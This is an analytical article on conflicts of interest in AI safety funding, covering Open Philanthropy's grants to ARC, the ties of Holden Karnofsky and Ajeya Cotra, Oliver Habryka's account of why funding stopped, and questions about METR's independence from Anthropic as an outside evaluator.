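Each grant investigator keeps a list of relationships and financial interests that might overlap with their work, and updates it at least once a year. The list covers family, partners, close friends, past employers, professional mentors and anyone who supports the investigator financially. The legal team reviews the list with the organisation's leadership, and sometimes with the investigator. The team then lists the "material conflicts" and decides what the investigator must do about each one.

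For a mild conflict, telling the grant's other approvers may be enough. For a more serious one, the legal team can bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Its choice depends on how strong the conflict is, how biased the decision might be or look, and whether anyone else could reasonably do the review. At the start of each new investigation or renewal, the investigator must make sure their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict.

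This version of the summary dates from 2025, so the rules may have been different in 2022. It is also unclear about what happens when one of the leaders the legal team would normally consult has the conflict. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* keeps the same basic steps and adds a passage on nonprofit boards. The funder generally discourages staff from joining grantees' boards but allows it under certain conditions.

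In 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing the "relationship disclosures" it used to attach to grants, as a critic later reminded Holden Karnofsky. So the lack of a disclosure on ARC's grant pages isn't evidence that nobody had a conflict.

### Karnofsky's and Cotra's roles

Open Philanthropy awarded ARC grants in March and November 2022. Karnofsky was co-CEO of Open Philanthropy that year, and ARC's filings also list him as ARC's unpaid secretary and treasurer. Cause IQ's summary of the 2023 return lists him as a "past treasurer". A Form 990 covers anyone who held office at any point in the year, so these entries don't prove that he was an officer in both March and November.

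This was a conflict under the policy's definition even though ARC didn't pay him. He could have dealt with it by leaving the decisions to colleagues, but there is no public record of whether he did. He had held such a role before, when he joined OpenAI's board as part of an arrangement that included a $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy may have seen a post at a grantee partly as a way to monitor how its money was used.

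Karnofsky also had a close tie to Anthropic, which ARC Evals tested. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. An earlier version of the page lists him as an unpaid adviser while he was Open Philanthropy's Director of AI Strategy. When he stopped running Open Philanthropy, he wrote that his new role would carry no authority over grants, and that the organization would benefit from "less ambiguity" about his part in its funding decisions. He joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 article in the newsletter *Inside the Black Box*. METR now describes him as no longer affiliated.

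Karnofsky's marriage alone seems unlikely to explain why METR has no Open Philanthropy grant. METR could reasonably have worried about taking money from a funder with these connections, but it kept him as an adviser, arguably a more direct link to Anthropic than a grant approved by his colleagues would have been.

Ajeya Cotra had more direct responsibility for technical grants after 2022. According to METR's *Ajeya Cotra*, she led Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety programme in 2024 and helped plan its AI giving strategy in 2025. Her earlier work there included forecasting when transformative AI might arrive. She is now a member of METR's technical staff, where she and Hjalmar Wijk led the research for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

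Open Philanthropy didn't treat every tie of this kind as disqualifying. Redwood Research's *Ajeya Cotra* lists Cotra as a board member of the AI safety nonprofit while she led Open Philanthropy's technical grantmaking. Redwood had received a total of about $25 million from Open Philanthropy, but her seat didn't necessarily bring in money. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, the year she ran the programme, and its tax filing doesn't show why.

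### Habryka's explanation

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, wrote in an online comment that Open Philanthropy was no longer funding ARC "because of COIs between Paul and Ajeya", meaning conflicts of interest between Christiano and Cotra. He didn't describe the conflicts. The comment seems to date from 2024, because he mentions OpenAI's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 and Open Philanthropy's recent withdrawal from several causes.

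Habryka gave a somewhat different account in a footnote, saying that ARC and METR had mostly "been trying to avoid taking Open Phil money" to minimise conflicts. He guessed that they could have got funding otherwise. He later added that Christiano had been avoiding the money "for other reasons", which he did not explain. If Open Philanthropy held back because of Cotra, it judged that an independent reviewer or a recusal was not enough, but if ARC and METR never asked, Open Philanthropy's staff may not have had a decision to make.

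Habryka has never spoken for any of the three organisations, and he introduced the comment as speculation, saying he was more likely than usual to be wrong about the subject. He was also complaining that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund Lightcone or many other groups he admired. But he thought ARC could have had the money, which didn't support his complaint, so he is less likely to have shaped the story to suit his argument.

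The timing fits his account fairly well, since ARC's larger grant ran out the year Cotra led the programme most likely to consider renewing it. Another commenter in the same discussion counted only two technical AI safety grantmakers on Open Philanthropy's website, so an independent reviewer could have been hard to find. The conflict could have affected METR too, because Christiano served on its board. But he had left ARC's staff by then, which should have made the conflict there somewhat easier to manage.

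One objection is that Open Philanthropy had funded ARC twice in 2022. Habryka replied that the grants proved little, since Open Philanthropy had funded almost everyone on his list that year, directly or indirectly. He conceded that they were slightly better evidence in ARC's case, because they showed the conflict was "overcomable". That seems right, although the conflict may have been easier to overcome before Cotra led technical grantmaking.

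No known public statement from ARC, METR or the funder confirms his explanation. Barnes came closest when she wrote that METR's concern for independence shapes "our funding options", but she then discussed payments from AI companies and may not have had Open Philanthropy in mind. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes METR as having "deliberately diversified away" from this funder, without quoting anyone at METR or citing a document. The article is also careless in places, giving $336 million as both the funder's AI safety giving since 2017 and its giving to all causes since 2011, when the total for all causes is more than $4 billion. Its claim about METR's intentions may be only an inference from METR's list of donors.

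Cotra recently left the funder and Christiano returned to ARC, so the conflict that Habryka described should no longer prevent a grant to ARC. Habryka's account will look more plausible if Coefficient Giving now funds ARC, but if it doesn't, there may have been other reasons all along, including ARC's own preferences.

### The claim that Open Philanthropy funded METR

The commenter who counted the grantmakers also wrote that Open Philanthropy's technical grants went mostly to "MATS and METR and Apollo and FAR", along with some academics. This contradicts Habryka's account, and the claim about METR doesn't match the grant records. The commenter may have been thinking of ARC's 2022 grants.

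The remark was right about MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $20 million from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures in 2025. More than three quarters of it came through two intermediaries, the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, so someone who looked only for direct payments from Good Ventures would have found less than $5 million. Unlike METR, however, MATS credits Coefficient Giving by name.

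A 2026 news digest also listed METR among Coefficient Giving's grantees, relying on the article *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. But *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says that Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to METR's "predecessor", meaning ARC, and presents METR as having found its money elsewhere. The digest is therefore not evidence of a grant to METR.

The source of METR's newest funding is a little less certain. In August 2026, METR announced around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, but its summary of the news doesn't name the donors. The total is more than four times METR's award from the Audacious Project, so the donors could include a large new one, though nothing suggests Coefficient Giving in particular.

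### The effect on other organisations

Habryka thought ARC and METR's choice had hurt the rest of the field by leaving it more dependent on Open Philanthropy, because "a really huge fraction" of the money from other donors had gone to these two organisations. For example, a donor with $3 million might want to support both METR and a group that Open Philanthropy won't fund. The donor can give the other group the full $3 million if METR takes Open Philanthropy's money, but the two compete for the donor's money if METR refuses.

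The available figures don't support "a really huge fraction" of all other funding. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that the $336 million was 30% to 40% of tracked AI safety funding, which implies that other sources gave roughly $500 million to $780 million. ARC and METR had raised about $27 million from other donors by the end of 2024, not counting ARC's transfer to METR. That is about 3% to 6% of the funding from other sources, though the estimate is rough and covers a longer period.

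Habryka may have been thinking only of private donors who would consider groups that Open Philanthropy had turned down. His argument is much stronger for those donors. For example, some of the $3.2 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for ARC Evals could plausibly have gone to other applicants. The argument is weaker for the Audacious Project, whose backers would probably not have given METR's $17 million to a small AI safety group in Berkeley. METR seems to have brought new donors into the field as well as competing for existing ones.

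Taking Open Philanthropy's money would also have given the funder influence over METR. The other groups might have had more choice of donors, but the field would have had one fewer prominent organisation independent of Open Philanthropy. METR assesses companies, and one of them had family ties to the funder's co-founder, so it is reasonable to think that METR's independence was worth keeping even if it left the other groups with less choice of donors.

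### METR's independence from Anthropic

METR has avoided Open Philanthropy's money but has still been accused of being too close to Anthropic. This concern became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is Daniela Amodei's brother, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He named METR as an example and compared the arrangement to supervisors who work inside banks. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun receiving such access.

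Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, has no power that Anthropic can't take away, and is not meaningfully independent. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same standard.

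That standard would have been too strict for the informal tests of 2023, but it is fairer now that Anthropic presents METR's work as a form of public accountability. Still, people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them often know people at the companies, and excluding them all might leave few capable evaluators. One early critic who questioned METR's independence accepted that no other candidate seemed better placed.

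METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. It has been fairly frank about Anthropic's control over publication. In an appendix to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic could veto publication of the whole review, and that METR reworded one minor point to reveal less about the model's training. METR wanted to limit such rights to redactions in future. It made some progress with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which the participating companies had no right to approve, although METR warned that the pilot was not designed to provide "robust accountability".

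By November, Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR could disclose whether the redactions affected its findings. METR reported that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely more on METR's judgement, which makes its staff's ties to Anthropic more important.

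In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside evaluations, allows an evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that its employment check misses pending job offers. The point about donors matters for METR because Jaan Tallinn, who was probably ARC's largest known donor and has also supported METR, led Anthropic's $124 million investment round in May 2021. METR refused Open Philanthropy's money but still had a donor with a stake in Anthropic.

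Even with different donors, METR would need Anthropic's permission to study the company's unreleased models, and a harsh report could make Anthropic less willing to grant it next time. Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators should hold no equity in a company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but it would struggle to do this part of its work without Anthropic's cooperation.
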